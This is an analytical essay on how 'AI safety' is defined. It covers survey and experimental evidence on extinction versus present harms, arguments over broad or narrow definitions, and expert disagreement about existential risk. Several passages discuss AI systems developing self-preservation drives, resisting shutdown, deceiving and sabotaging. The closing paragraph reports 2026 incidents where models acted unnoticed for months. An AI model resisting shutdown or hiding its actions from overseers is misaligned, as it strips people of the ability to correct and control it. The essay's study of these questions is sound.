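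A better test would start with several copies of one model and repair a different fault in each, such as racial bias, flattery, insecure code or cheating. Researchers who did not know which copy was which could then test them all for deception and sabotage. If every repair reduced deception and sabotage, the case for treating AI's harms as one subject would be much stronger. If only the repair for cheating did, the Future of Life Institute would be right to ask applicants for a plan.

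### Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates extreme risks, complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Many researchers who work on bias also worry that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already harming.

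Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

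The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The equivalent ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second of these increases could easily be chance. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

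In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third, larger experiment. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction seems fair.

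The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. People also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. A finance ministry with a fixed budget has to spend less on one thing to spend more on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, says that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

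Talk of extinction can do this kind of damage only if it changes what institutions do, and does so at the expense of work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts both steps. It suggests that technology executives are prominent in the debate because they were already rich and powerful, and that companies in many industries resist regulation without mentioning extinction. These doubts are sensible, but they rest on arguments about causes rather than measurements of where money went.

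The risk that work on extinction will crowd out work on bias depends a good deal on who funds it. Open Philanthropy was already worried about advanced AI when it called for technical research, so there is little reason to think its money would otherwise have gone to studies of biased hiring. The British institute is a more plausible example, since it has a limited number of specialists and dropped bias while expanding its work on loss of control. But it also expanded its work on crime, so extinction was at most one of several topics competing for those specialists.

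An analyst could answer the question better with budget records than with another survey. They could find government research agencies that began funding work on extreme risks after 2023, match each with a similar agency that did not, and compare how their spending on bias and privacy changed. If that spending fell only at the agencies that had taken up extreme risks, the critics would have a strong case. The comparison would have to allow for changes of government, since a new minister may oppose research on bias for reasons unrelated to extreme risks.

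### Does a broad definition win allies or dilute the aim?

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) reports Yudkowsky's view that most people who work on AI bias have been very scornful of extinction risk. Yudkowsky guessed that they were trying to broaden every term for work against extinction, including "AI safety", "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He also argued that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to lend fairly are different problems and deserve different names.

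Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made a milder version of the second point when he told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Someone who had attended a meeting of White House advisers feared that grouping content moderation with bioweapons would lead conservatives to dismiss all of it as "woke AI".

Alondra Nelson gave the opposite history. She told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had worked on safe algorithms first and had always defined safety broadly, and that the British institute had tried to narrow the definition. She listed young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers as safety issues, and said that all had some support from both American parties. In her view, a broad definition brings in voters and politicians who have no interest in superintelligence.

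Neither history fits the evidence very well. The accusation about motives has little support, since "Concrete Problems" had already broadened the phrase, and its writers did not scorn the larger danger. Nelson is right that people had long worked to make algorithms safe, but Albergotti recalls that, until recently, people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields.

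The renaming of the British and American institutes partly tests the political predictions. British ministers dropped bias but kept some of the less divisive subjects that Nelson had mentioned, such as fraud, which fits the warning about "woke AI" rather well. The British case is weaker support for the fear that a broad definition would end work on preventing extinction, because the institute still has a large alignment programme.

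The American case is harder to interpret. Individual rights and loss of control disappeared together from the centre's stated remit, which might suggest that including unpopular subjects led to the removal of others. But an administration that disliked regulation might have objected just as much to an institute devoted only to runaway AI. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of the definition from that of an election. Canada and Singapore have kept "safety" in their institutes' names, which suggests that the word is not a liability everywhere.

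The evidence on what gets the public's attention is better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure. They say that people find it hard to think about their own deaths or imagine exponential growth, and that extinction has no obvious connection to their lives. They also say that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they checked their account by testing messages. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms is consistent with this.

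But people who are concerned about AI may not support any particular policy. A parent who joins a campaign out of concern about teenagers using chatbots may want age limits, and lose interest once a government introduces them. ControlAI has won allies in the British Parliament with a narrow message, which suggests that this approach can also work, at least with people whose job is to listen to lobbyists.

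Campaigners could settle much of this by briefing half of a group of legislators on extinction alone and the other half on extinction, fraud and job losses, then asking them all to sign on to the same bill to restrict superintelligence. If the broader briefing won more signatures, Nelson's case would look strong. If it raised more general concern but won fewer signatures, Yudkowsky would be right about dilution, whatever anyone's motives were.

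### Why experts disagree about existential risk

How broad a definition of AI safety someone prefers depends partly on how likely they think AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.) About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

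Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 35% agreed that people could always turn AI off, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge.

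Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally ask whether it works properly and who is using it, which leads towards the engineering or security definition. To them, the loss-of-control definition seems to describe an imaginary problem.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Instrumental convergence, which would lead AI systems to resist being switched off, is basic to the case for worrying about loss of control, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

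Unfamiliarity probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them had a clear effect on people's views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that the disagreement would disappear if sceptics read more about the subject.

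The survey's wording may also hide disagreement about what counts as a catastrophe. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Those answers can be consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but respondents may also have had different catastrophes in mind. One complained that the usual account of catastrophe was about rogue AI and left out slow harms such as inequality and autonomous weapons that make military confrontation more common. Someone with that view could be very concerned about catastrophic risks without worrying much about loss of control.

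Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% replied. Those already interested in AI safety may have been most likely to answer. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey. The survey came before the break-ins of 2026. In those incidents people could still turn the models off, but they first had to notice what the models were doing, and Anthropic did not find one January incident until August.
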